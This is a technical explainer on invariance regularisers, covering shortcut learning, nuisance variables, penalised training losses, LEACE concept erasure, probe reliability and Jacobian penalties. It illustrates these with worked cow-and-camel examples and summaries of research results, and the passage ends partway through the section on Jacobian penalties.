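# Invariance regularisers: training losses that penalise dependence on a nuisance

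## Shortcuts, nuisance variables and the penalised training loss

An invariance regulariser is an extra term in a machine-learning model's loss function. Ordinary training adjusts the model to predict the labels of its training examples as well as it can. The extra term raises the loss whenever the model's output or internal activations depend on a property of the input that the designer wants it to ignore. Researchers add such terms because models often base their predictions on something that merely occurred alongside the right answer in the training data, and then fail when the two no longer occur together.

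The usual illustration is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), in which most cows in a photo collection stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network trained on these photos fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it reached a low training error just by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) had already reported much the same result with real photographs. A commercial image-tagging service labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for two pictures of cows by the sea.

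Beery and colleagues also measured the effect, using motion-triggered wildlife cameras that each watch one fixed scene. Their classifier misidentified 19.06% of animals at locations it had seen in training and 41.04% at new locations in the same region. Cropping each image to the animal lowered both figures, to 8.14% and 19.56%, yet the error still more than doubled at new locations, so scenery around the animal can't be the whole explanation. (These are 2018 networks, and the numbers say little about current ones.)

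### Why ordinary training settles on the background

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises only the average loss over the training examples. Suppose the training set has 1,000 photographs: 450 cows on grass, 50 cows on sand, 450 camels on sand and 50 camels on grass. A rule based only on the background classifies 900 correctly, while a rule based on the animal classifies all 1,000 correctly. Even though the animal rule is more accurate, ERM often produces a model that relies on the background.

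Networks use the background partly because it is easier to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). Hermann and colleagues generated datasets with two hidden features, varied both quantities, and compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data. Linear models stayed close to the optimum. Networks with even one nonlinear hidden layer relied too much on the more available feature, and deeper networks did so more. When one feature was sufficiently more available than the other, networks favoured it even if it was the worse predictor. In an image version, the two features were the colours of a circle and a square, and a standard image network relied on the colour of the larger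 shape even when it predicted the label less well. Hermann and colleagues suggest that networks may use backgrounds because they usually cover more pixels than the animals in front of them.

The order of learning matters too. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network whose correct label depends on whether two input coordinates agree, which takes a nonlinear computation. A third coordinate matches the label in most examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that gradient descent learns to use the third coordinate first, and exponentially fast. By then the network classifies the majority of examples with a wide margin, so they contribute little to the gradient and learning of the correct rule stalls. In the photo collection, the network would have to learn the difference between a cow and a camel mostly from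 the 100 unusual pictures. The full theorem covers only the extreme case in which the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the input dimension grows. For a fixed share, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the correct rule but also keeps the shortcut.

More data can help if the exceptions to a simple rule take long enough to describe. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression, where a learner minimises the combined length of its rule and the corrections for every label the rule gets wrong. The background rule needs 100 corrections with 1,000 photographs and 100,000 with a million, at which point a more complicated rule about animal shape makes the total description shorter. The theory also predicts cases where limiting the data keeps a model from learning a complex but unreliable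 cue.

### The vocabulary

Here the background is a *nuisance variable*, written $Z$, a property of the input that should not influence the prediction. Writing style and answer length are other examples. Whoever builds the model decides which properties count as nuisances. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) point out in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that using a film's genre to predict the sentiment of a review may or may not be reasonable, depending on the application. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, use the term more narrowly, for a variable that affects the input but is statistically independent of the label. Their definition would exclude the pasture, which causes errors because it correlates with "cow".

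The *core feature* is the part of the input that predicts the label for the intended reason, such as the shape of the animal. A *shortcut* is a prediction rule that uses the nuisance because it correlates with the label in the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formalises this by requiring that the spurious feature add information about the label beyond the core feature during training, but not during deployment. This definition is slightly too narrow here. The animal fully determines the label "cow", so the background adds no information even in training, but a network can still use the shortcut, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof.

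A network maps each input $x$ to a vector of internal activations, the *representation* $\phi(x)$. The last part of the network, the *head* $h$, turns the representation into a prediction $h(\phi(x))$. An *environment* is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, and the nuisance may relate to the label differently from one environment to another. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of two countries, one where 80% of the cow pictures show green pasture and one where 90% do.

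### The penalised loss

Nearly all the methods that follow minimise an objective of the form

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(h(\phi(x_i)),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\Omega(\phi,h).$$

The sum is the task loss, the average error $\ell$ of the predictions against the labels $y_i$. The penalty $\Omega$ measures dependence on the nuisance and equals zero when the chosen kind of invariance holds. The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength, and at $\lambda=0$ the objective is plain ERM.

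Suppose, with invented numbers, that training could end in one of three places:

| What the prediction depends on | Task loss | Penalty | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background and animal | 0.10 | 0.40 | **0.10** | 0.50 | 40.10 |
| Almost only the animal | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.25 | **0.26** | 1.25 |
| Nothing (always 50:50) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | **0.69** |

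The lowest total in each column is in bold. With no penalty, the network that uses the shortcut has the lowest total. The animal-based network has the lowest once $\lambda$ passes about 0.4, and beyond about 44 the best solution is a network that ignores its input. This last outcome is called *collapse*. A constant prediction doesn't depend on the background, so its penalty is zero and its total stays at 0.69 (the logarithm of 2, the loss of a coin-flip guess) at every $\lambda$. The animal-based network would have a lower total than the constant at every $\lambda$ if its penalty were exactly zero. Real networks keep some dependence on the background, so a large enough $\lambda$ raises their total above 0.69.

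Collapse happens in practice. Veitch and colleagues trained a text classifier on sentence pairs, where negation words such as "not" are correlated with the label "contradiction". A suitable penalty raised accuracy on the hardest groups of examples, but too strong a penalty made the classifier return the same label for every input. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly note that a regression predictor that uses no features is perfectly invariant and nearly useless.

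The value of $\lambda$ can only be interpreted together with the penalty it multiplies. *BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) penalises the squared distance between the average representations of two groups within each class, such as blond men and blond women. It uses $\lambda=20$ by default and $\lambda=1$ when it combines the penalty with a method that multiplies the weight of some examples by 50. The penalty also depends on the scale of the activations. Halving every activation and doubling the head's weights cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing the predictions, so a falling penalty is weak evidence that anything useful has changed.

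Choosing $\lambda$ usually requires data with nuisance labels as well. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) observe in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that nearly all methods in this literature, including those that train without these labels, use them in the validation data to tune their settings.

### Four meanings of invariance

The penalty $\Omega$ can stand for quite different requirements:

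1. Orthogonality: the representation has no component along the nuisance direction, a vector along which examples shift when the nuisance changes.
2. Insensitivity: the prediction stays the same when an example moves along that direction.
3. Statistical independence: the prediction has the same distribution for every value of the nuisance, either over all examples (marginal independence) or among examples with the same label (conditional independence).
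4. Stable prediction across environments: a single head is optimal on the representation in every training environment at once, which is the aim of invariant risk minimisation (IRM).

They also need different data. Orthogonality requires finding the direction, typically by using nuisance labels to compare the average representations of grass and sand photographs.

Insensitivity is easiest to train with pairs of inputs that differ only in the nuisance, such as one cow pasted onto two backgrounds. Pairs also allow a stricter requirement that Veitch and colleagues call *counterfactual invariance*, which means that the prediction for an example would not change if only its nuisance changed. People make pairs by swapping names in a text, editing images with generative models or paying crowdworkers to rewrite passages. This can be hard for language, for example when the edit must change the sentiment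 of a whole document and nothing else.

Enforcing statistical independence requires a nuisance label for each training example but no paired examples, and data from a single environment is enough. But it constrains groups of predictions rather than individual ones, so a model can satisfy it and still change its answer when a particular photograph is edited.

To encourage stable prediction, the designer needs to record only which environment each example came from and doesn't have to name the nuisance. But the relationship between the nuisance and the label must differ between environments. If exactly 90% of cows stood on grass in both countries, and the share of camels on grass was also the same in both, the background rule would be as stable as the animal rule, and the penalty could not favour either one.

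### Measuring whether a shortcut has gone

*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy over all combinations of label and nuisance value. In the collection of 1,000 photographs, the background rule scores 90% on average and 0% on cows on sand. Waterbirds is a benchmark of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues report that ERM reaches 98.1% average accuracy and 74.9% worst-group accuracy on it. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) also reports an equally weighted average over the groups, to check that a gain for the worst group doesn't lower accuracy on the others.

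*Belief-Sim* (2026) defines the *flip rate* as the share of examples whose predicted label changes when an editor removes or perturbs the shortcut feature. Veitch and colleagues planted an artificial nuisance in the words "the" and "a" of product reviews, then reversed it. Their best models' predictions flipped on 1.4% of reviews with a conditional-independence penalty and on 2.8% with a marginal one. An edit can change more than the nuisance, so a control is useful. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026), which audits classifiers for dependence on the X-ray view, also rescores each image after a mirror flip, a small geometric distortion or a colour change, none of which changes the view.

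The third measure is *nuisance recoverability*. A researcher freezes the network and trains a new classifier, usually a linear probe, to predict the nuisance from the representation. Accuracy near chance suggests that the representation holds no information about the nuisance that this kind of probe can use. Such information can be hard to remove. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025), a debiasing method replaced 100 of the 512 coordinates of face embeddings, and linear probes for race, gender and age lost less than 1% of their accuracy.

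These measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network. Suppose the representation has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$. Coordinate $a$ is $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, and $b$ is $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. The head predicts "cow" when its score is positive.

| Head's score | Worst-group accuracy | Flip rate when the background changes | Probe accuracy for the background |
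|---|---|---|---|
| $a+2b$ | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| $a+0.5b$ | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| $a$ | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| always "cow" | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The head with score $a$ ignores the background, but the probe can still recover the background perfectly from $b$. The probe's result is therefore unchanged, even though worst-group accuracy and flip rate indicate that the shortcut is gone. Flip rate alone can't distinguish this head from the collapsed head that always answers "cow". It also misses the partial dependence of $a+0.5b$, whose probability for a cow (under the usual logistic formula) drops from 82% on grass to 62% on sand without crossing the threshold. Both *Belief-Sim* and Veitch and colleagues report the average change in predicted probability for this reason or a similar one.

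Real networks behave much like the toy case. Kirichenko and colleagues took ERM networks, froze their representations and retrained only the last layer on a small dataset in which every group had equal weight. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. The representation already contained the core feature, but the original last layer had put too much weight on the background. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) extends the finding to group DRO, which concentrates training on the worst-performing group, and attributes most of its advantage to better weighting in the last layer. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that last-layer retraining on medical data can raise worst-group accuracy but still leave the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

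Deng and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, on celebrity photographs where the task is to recognise blond hair and the nuisance is gender. A group DRO network reached 86.3% worst-group accuracy, but a probe recovered gender from its representation 92.5% of the time. When they trained a new head for hair colour on the original, biased data, worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, about the same as for an ERM representation (40.0%). Neither result shows that the original head was using gender, as Deng and colleagues warn. The 86.3% is the relevant figure for someone who ships the network as it is, but it is badly misleading for someone who plans to reuse the representation and train new heads on biased data.

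Adding their penalty on group averages brought the new head up to 64.1% and the gender probe down to 72.2%. This is a real improvement, but the gender information is far from erased. Women make up about 58% of the training photographs by Kirichenko and colleagues' count, so a probe that had learned nothing could score roughly 58% by always predicting "female".

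## Keeping a representation orthogonal to a nuisance direction

Orthogonality, the simplest of the four kinds of invariance, assumes that replacing sand with grass shifts every photograph's representation along roughly the same nuisance direction $v$. If the representation has no component along $v$, no head can use the difference between sand and grass. The designer has to estimate $v$ and then remove or penalise the component along it, and many of the failures come from a bad estimate.

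### Estimating the direction

The cheapest estimate is the difference of group means,

$$v=\mathbb{E}[\phi(x)\mid Z=+1]-\mathbb{E}[\phi(x)\mid Z=-1].$$

The nuisance direction can also be the weight vector of a linear probe trained to predict the nuisance. A third option requires pairs of inputs that differ only in the nuisance. The designer subtracts one representation from the other in each pair and takes the leading principal components of these differences, which are the few directions that account for most of their variation. *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces* (Kirti and Zylberberg, 2026) does this with clean and corrupted copies of the same blood cell images.

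When the nuisance correlates with the label, the difference between group means doesn't point along the nuisance direction. Suppose each of the 1,000 photographs is represented by $(y,z)$, where $y$ is $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, and $z$ is $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. $y$ and $z$ agree in 90% of the photographs. The average grass photograph is at $(0.8,\,1)$, because most grass photographs show cows, and the average sand photograph is at $(-0.8,\,-1)$. The difference is $(1.6,\,2)$, about 39 degrees off the true nuisance axis $(0,1)$.

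Projecting out this vector leaves one coordinate, $0.78y-0.62z$. The distance of a cow on grass from the boundary between cows and camels falls from 1 to about 0.16, while a cow on sand now lies at 1.41. A retrained head can still classify every photograph correctly, but 90% of them now lie very close to the boundary. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 on each original coordinate, the error rate for these photographs would rise from about 2% to 38%.

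The problem is worse if the old head is kept. A head that uses only the first coordinate scored both cows 1 before the projection. Afterwards it scores the cow on grass 0.12 and the cow on sand 1.10, so the projection has made a classifier that ignored the background depend on it.

Comparing means within each label fixes this. The mean for cows on grass minus the mean for cows on sand is $(0,2)$, and the difference for camels is the same. Projecting out this direction leaves $y$ and its margin of 1 intact. Paired differences give the same axis because the animal cancels. Ordinary group means also give it when the dataset is balanced, with each animal appearing equally often on each background.

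A drawback of within-label means is that they depend on the rare groups, and there are only 50 cows on sand. In a 512-dimensional representation with the same noise on every coordinate, the background direction estimated from the cow photographs alone would typically be about 40 degrees off. The error points in random directions, so projecting out the estimate destroys little of the core feature, but it leaves nearly two thirds of the length of the background signal.

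### The penalties

Three common penalties use $v$ or the nuisance labels directly. The table gives their values for a head that uses only the animal, with $v=(0,1)$, on the original representation and on one without the background.

| Penalty | Formula | Value on $(y,z)$ | Value on $(y,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared projection on $v$ (unit length) | $\frac1n\sum_i (v^\top\phi(x_i))^2$ | 1 | 0 |
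| Squared cosine between $v$ and the head's weights $w$ | $(v^\top w)^2/(\lVert v\rVert^2\lVert w\rVert^2)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Squared cross-covariance with $Z$ | $\lVert \mathrm{Cov}(\phi,Z)\rVert^2$ | 1.64 | 0.64 |
| Squared cross-covariance within each label | $\lVert \mathrm{Cov}(\phi,Z\mid Y)\rVert^2$ | 0.13 | 0 |

The squared cosine constrains only the head. It is already zero for a head that ignores the background, and it doesn't remove the background from the representation, so a new head trained on that representation can still use it. For a linear head, a zero cosine also means that moving an example along $v$ doesn't change the prediction. Jacobian penalties, covered in the next section, extend this to nonlinear heads.

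The cross-covariance is the average product of the representation's and the nuisance's deviations from their means. For a binary nuisance it is proportional to the difference of group means, so penalising it pulls the two means together. The representation $(y,0)$ contains nothing about the background except what the animal implies, but the loss still penalises it, as the 0.64 in the last column shows. With a large enough $\lambda$, the network has to discard information about the animal too. The within-label version doesn't have this problem. An example is the penalty on group averages within each class that Deng and colleagues used on the celebrity photographs.

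A fourth penalty applies when the network computes separate embeddings for content and style. Kim's (2026) master's thesis, *Voiced-Aware Style Extraction and Style Direction Adjustment for Expressive Text-to-Speech*, adds the squared inner products between the two embeddings to a speech synthesiser's loss, with a weight of 0.02. Gradients from this term reach only the style embedding, so the penalty can't distort the content. On its own, the penalty lowered the word error rate from 15.38% to 13.66% but raised the pitch error from 8.53 to 9.74 Hz, apparently because it also removed some of the intonation. Adding a loss that ties style to the low-frequency part of the sound lowered these to 12.64% and 8.27 Hz.

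Orthogonal embeddings can hold the same information. If the content embedding is $(u,0)$ and the style embedding is $(0,u)$, their inner product is zero for every input, but each determines the other.

The squared projection can also be used to learn the directions while the nuisance differences stay fixed. Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, look for directions in a frozen language model that reconstruct the effect of edits that change a sentence's meaning, and they penalise the squared response of those directions to paraphrases. Some "orthogonality regularisation" involves no nuisance. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, train thousands of learned features of a language model to be nearly orthogonal to one another, so that editing one disturbs the others less.

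### Hard projection and the LEACE theorem

Hard projection replaces $\phi$ with $\phi-(v^\top\phi)\,v$ for a unit vector $v$. It has no $\lambda$ to tune and removes the component along $v$ completely, whereas a penalty lets the network keep some of that component if it helps the task enough. Neither method corrects a poorly chosen $v$. Concept ablation fine-tuning (2025) applies hard projection inside a language model during fine-tuning, so the model has to fit the new data without the directions the designer has ruled out.

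Belrose and colleagues worked out in *LEACE* (2023) exactly what an edit must achieve to stop linear predictors. They prove that the following conditions are equivalent:

1. Every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with $Z$.
2. Every nuisance group has the same mean representation.
3. No linear predictor of $Z$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, for any convex loss (a family that includes squared error and cross-entropy).

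If the groups have equal means, no linear predictor can beat a constant under a convex loss. Replacing each example with its group's mean never increases a linear predictor's loss, and when the means are equal, the predictor then gives every example the same output. The converse holds for cross-entropy. If a constant is optimal, the gradient with respect to the predictor's weights is zero at that constant. That gradient is proportional to the difference between the means, so the means must be equal.

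Many edits satisfy the condition, and *LEACE* picks the one that changes the representation least in mean squared distance. Write $g=\mathrm{Cov}(\phi,Z)$, $\Sigma=\mathrm{Cov}(\phi)$ and $\mu$ for the mean representation. For a binary nuisance and an invertible $\Sigma$, the edit is

$$\phi\;\mapsto\;\phi-\frac{g^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi-\mu)}{g^\top\Sigma^{-1}g}\;g.$$

The numerator is, up to a constant, the least-squares estimate of the nuisance from the representation. The edit subtracts the difference-of-means vector $g$ in proportion to that estimate. This is generally an oblique projection, because $g$ is usually not perpendicular to the hyperplane that the points are moved onto. *MidSteer* (2026) shows in a corollary that the plain steering edit that deletes a concept direction is the same as LEACE when the activations have zero mean, unit variances and no correlations.

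In the worked example, LEACE turns $(y,z)$ into $(y-0.8z,\,0)$. The mean squared change is 1.64, against 1.78 for the perpendicular projection, and a cow on grass ends up at 0.2 instead of 0.16. This gain is small, and a different algorithm can't do much better, because every linear score in this two-dimensional representation that has zero covariance with $z$ is a multiple of $y-0.8z$. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes LEACE alongside a related method, SPLINCE, which also preserves the representation's covariance with the task label. Here SPLINCE could only rescale the same combination. The damage comes from requiring zero covariance over all the photographs when the animal correlates with the background.

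*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) proves the general version. When binary task and nuisance labels are associated, a representation can't satisfy the zero-covariance condition both over the whole dataset and within each task label while keeping any linear task signal. Suppose the grass and sand means match within each label, and call the shared mean $m_+$ for cows and $m_-$ for camels. The overall difference between the grass and sand means is then $\beta(m_+-m_-)$, where $\beta$ is the share of cows among grass examples minus their share among sand examples (0.8 in the example). This is zero only if the association is absent or the two animals have the same mean, which leaves no linear task signal.

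A designer therefore has to choose between removing the nuisance overall and removing it within each label. After LEACE, the cows sit at 0.2 on grass and 1.8 on sand, so anyone who knows that the animal is a cow can identify the background perfectly. He and colleagues found this leftover information in all four vision models they tested on 85 pairs of celebrity-photograph attributes. They also tested chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the nuisance was the presence of a chest tube, which is used to treat it. An attacker using LEACE-edited representations detected the tube less accurately than one who guessed from the diagnosis alone, which would look like success in a standard audit. Among patients with the same diagnosis, however, the tube was still detectable. Their within-label variant of LEACE recovered most of the lost task accuracy, and its within-label leakage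 stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. The within-label version is usually the better target for preventing shortcuts, because a correlation between animal and background in the training data is no reason to discard information about the animal.

The LEACE theorem is also limited to convex losses, which exclude classification accuracy, so a linear classifier may still detect the nuisance. In the worked example, $y-0.8z$ has zero covariance with the background, but its sign still equals $y$ and so matches the background in 90% of photographs. A logistic probe trained on this coordinate would nevertheless output a constant and have chance accuracy.

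A bigger gap is that a nonlinear model can still recover the nuisance. Take two independent features $a$ and $b$, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and a nuisance $z=ab$. The covariance of $a$ with $z$ is the average of $a^2b=b$, which is zero, and the same holds for $b$. Both nuisance groups have mean $(0,0)$, so the difference of means gives no direction to remove, the covariance penalty is zero and LEACE changes nothing. But the product of the two coordinates is exactly the nuisance, and a network with one hidden layer can learn to compute it. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer of a language model in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. This erases the nuisance again if an intermediate layer has made it linearly readable, but it doesn't guarantee anything about what the layers compute between erasures.

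### Why the direction has to be re-estimated

A frozen representation does not change further after an edit, but during training the earlier layers can adapt to the penalty, and it may be easiest for them to move the nuisance to another direction. Suppose the representation in the example has an empty third coordinate, making it $(y,z,0)$, and the penalty is the squared projection on the second coordinate only. The network can change the representation to $(y,0,z)$, and the head can move its weight from the second coordinate to the third. The penalty then falls from 1 to zero, while every prediction stays the same. The training loss favours moving $z$ over discarding it, because the shortcut still lowers the task loss.

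The designer therefore has to re-estimate $v$ during training. *Learning to Predict Zero* (Peralta, 2026) takes five update steps on the nuisance directions for every mini-batch. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) refreshes probe directions every 10 steps. With frequent updates, the procedure starts to resemble adversarial training, which keeps training a classifier to detect the nuisance while training the network to hide it.

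The covariance penalty avoids a stale $v$ because it recomputes the group means from each batch. But a random batch of 64 photographs contains about three cows on sand, so its within-label means are very noisy. Kirti and Zylberberg had a similar problem with a penalty that needs every class in every batch, and they used batches of 1,350 images for a dataset with 100 classes.

### Do probe directions point at the nuisance?

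*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) criticises any method that relies on a probe to locate the nuisance. It was already well known that a probe will use the core feature if that improves its accuracy. Kumar and colleagues prove that it may use this feature even when the nuisance coordinate alone gives 100% accuracy.

The proof concerns max-margin probes, which maximise the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression on separable data approaches the same solution if training runs long enough. Suppose the unusual photographs, cows on sand and camels on grass, have more pronounced backgrounds, at $\pm1.5$ on the second coordinate instead of $\pm1$. The true axis $(0,1)$ separates grass from sand perfectly, with a margin of 1. The nearest examples are all ordinary photographs, in which the animal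 is on its usual background, so tilting the probe towards the animal moves them further from the boundary. The margin is largest, at 1.21, when the tilt is 14 degrees, so the max-margin probe mixes the two features even though this doesn't improve its accuracy.

Projecting out the tilted direction then mixes the animal and the background in the remaining representation. Iterative null-space projection, a popular removal method, trains a probe, projects out its weights and repeats. Kumar and colleagues show that the first step can do damage that later steps can't undo, and that enough steps can erase the whole representation.

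Kumar and colleagues start from classifiers that don't use the nuisance, trained on examples with a single nuisance value. A sound removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. On a synthetic task with sentence length as the nuisance, repeated projection eventually reduced accuracy to 50%, and did so sooner when the correlation between label and nuisance was stronger. On sentence pairs with negation words as the nuisance, the classifier ended at random guessing for every correlation above zero. On two Twitter tasks, accuracy ended below 60%. Stopping early did not solve the problem. In one synthetic run where label and nuisance agreed 80% of the time, accuracy first dropped at iteration 27. By then, changing the sentence length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal. They report related failures for adversarial removal.

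This is strong evidence against projecting out one probe direction after another on correlated data, but weaker evidence against the whole approach. The proofs assume a frozen encoder, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, and the main null-space experiments also freeze the task classifier, so it can't adapt to the edited representation. LEACE partly addresses the objection because, for a binary nuisance, it removes a single direction in closed form and so can't destroy the whole representation. It still mixes the features, as $y-0.8z$ shows. Within-label estimates and balanced data address the correlation that causes the mixing, though they don't guarantee a clean probe in every finite sample. Kumar and colleagues recommend using pairs of inputs that differ only in the nuisance and penalising differences between their representations. Good pairs protect the core feature by construction, but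 the penalty removes only the aspects of the nuisance that vary within the pairs.

### Experiments from 2026

Peralta's poster, from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests the balanced-data remedy. The training images come from three standard datasets of small images. In 99% of the training images, an artificial style such as inverted brightness reveals which half of the classes the image belongs to. The method trains 16 orthonormal directions to predict the style, using a separate split without this correlation. The training loss then penalises the squared projection of the network's 128-dimensional representation onto these directions.

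| Dataset | Task accuracy, no penalty | Task accuracy, penalty | Style probe, no penalty | Style probe, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 78.8% | 78.5% | 99.2% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 38.3% | 38.5% | 94.9% | 86.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 67.7% | 72.4% | 81.2% | 75.4% |

Chance accuracy for the style probe is 50%. The penalty hides much of the style on MNIST but little elsewhere, and accuracy on test images without the correlation clearly improves only on SVHN. Training lasted five epochs, which helps explain the 38% on CIFAR-10. A second table on the poster gives 59.4% for the MNIST probe at the same penalty weight, so differences of several points may be noise. Peralta used only linear probes and left a comparison with LEACE to future work. A penalty would also need to outperform retraining the last layer on a balanced split, as Kirichenko and colleagues did,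 which is an option for anyone who has such a split.

Singh's study, from a student research workshop, penalises alignment between two probe directions, one for the task and one for the shortcut. It fine-tunes two language models with about a billion parameters on data where the shortcut matches the label 99% of the time. On sentiment classification with capital letters as the shortcut, accuracy on clean text rose from 69.6% to 79.6% for Llama and from 61.2% to 71.2% for Gemma. On sentence pairs with word overlap as the shortcut, it rose from 80.2% to 90.2% and from 81.3% to 91.3%. All four gains are exactly 10.0 points, which is a very odd coincidence across two models and two tasks. The results come from a single random seed and need replication before anyone relies on them.

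Singh also proposes the absolute cosine between the two probes as a warning sign, arguing that a shortcut does harm when its direction aligns with the task's. A third shortcut, a speaker tag in front of each review, had a cosine below 0.01, and the penalty didn't help there. But at the 99% ratio, Llama's accuracy was 30 points lower without the tag than with it, twice the gap for word overlap. A model can evidently rely on a shortcut even when the cosine between the probes is near zero.

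Kirti and Zylberberg's penalty needs no nuisance labels. It uses the class means $\mu_k$, the class frequencies $p_k$ and the covariance $S$ of the representation within classes:

$$\Omega=\sum_k p_k^2\,\mu_k^\top S\,\mu_k .$$

The loss penalises within-class variation along the directions of the class means. It doesn't penalise variation in other directions, so the network can lower the penalty by moving nuisance variation into those directions without removing it.

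On a task with eight types of blood cell, 61.0% of the variation caused by image corruptions such as blur lay in the space spanned by the class directions. The penalty reduced this to 16.3%. Average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 57.9% to 61.0%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 97.8% to 97.4%. Kirti and Zylberberg then estimated the 10 main corruption directions on validation images and projected them out of the test representations, which raised accuracy on corrupted images from 60.9% to 69.3%. The same projection made networks trained without the penalty worse, presumably because it removed class information along with the corruption.

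This may be the best argument for combining a penalty with a projection, since the penalty first makes the nuisance separable. The evidence comes from three random seeds of one architecture, with the projection tested on one dataset. The corruptions were unrelated to the cell type, so the experiment doesn't test shortcuts. A nuisance that correlates with the label shifts the class means, and the penalty then treats part of it as signal. In the worked example, the class means are $\pm(1,\,0.8)$, so they tilt about 39 degrees from the animal axis towards the background.

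*How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models* (2026) measures orthogonality in existing models without training for it. Chun, Jeong and Kim study robot controllers built on image and video generators. They change the camera angle, background, lighting or sensor noise in 40 clean scenes and record how far the generator's representation moves. *Nuisance orthogonality* is the share of that squared movement that lies outside the space spanned by differences between the clean scenes. They compute it before any robot training and compare it with the finished controller's success rate under the same kinds of change.

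Across nine generators, the average score ranged from 0.594, for a model whose controller succeeded 46.5% of the time, to 0.799, for one whose controller succeeded 89.0% of the time. Average score and average success rate correlate at about 0.91. The relationship is weaker for individual changes. Under altered lighting, one generator scored 0.682 and had a 90.9% success rate, while another scored 0.778 and had a 71.4% success rate. The generators also differ in architecture and pretraining data, so orthogonality may only correlate with whatever makes a generator good. The scores are low in absolute terms, since a random movement in a space of 3,000 dimensions would score about 0.99 against a 39-dimensional span. This means that even in the best of these generators, a change of lighting or camera partly resembles a change of scene.

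## Making predictions insensitive to movement along a nuisance direction

A prediction is insensitive to a nuisance direction if a small step along that direction doesn't change it. The representation may still encode the nuisance, as in the earlier toy example, where one head used only the animal coordinate $a$ and ignored the background coordinate $b$. Insensitivity is a weaker requirement than orthogonality, and a network can meet it without discarding nuisance information that also describes the animal. However, a new head could still learn the shortcut.

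Let $J(x)$ be the Jacobian of a function $f$ at the input $x$. This is the matrix of derivatives, with one row per output and one column per input coordinate. The function is insensitive along $v$ when $J(x)v=0$. The function $f$ can be the whole network, the head alone, or the layers that compute the representation. If the representation doesn't change with the nuisance, neither does the output of any head on top of it.

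### Small steps and the Jacobian penalty

Suppose the nuisance shifts an input by a small random displacement $\Delta$ with mean zero. To first order the output changes by $J\Delta$, so the average squared change is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x+\Delta)-f(x)\rVert^2\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^\top J^\top J\,\Delta\big]\;=\;\mathrm{Tr}\big(J^\top J\,\Sigma_\Delta\big),\qquad \Sigma_\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^\top].$$

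The last step uses the identity $\Delta^\top A\,\Delta=\mathrm{Tr}(A\,\Delta\Delta^\top)$, where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Penalising the squared change under small displacements therefore amounts to penalising squared derivatives, weighted by the displacement covariance $\Sigma_\Delta$. If every displacement lies along a unit vector $v$ and has variance $\sigma^2$, the penalty is $\sigma^2\lVert Jv\rVert^2$. If the displacement is noise of equal strength in all directions, the penalty is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of all squared derivatives. *The Matching Principle* (Rajput, 2026) proves that the approximation error shrinks at least as fast as $\sigma^3$ for functions whose Jacobian varies smoothly.

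A designer can penalise the squared change in the network's output, computing the change from derivatives or by running the network twice, with and without the displacement. For the score $a+0.5b$ and a step of 0.1 in the background $b$, both methods give a penalty of 0.0025.

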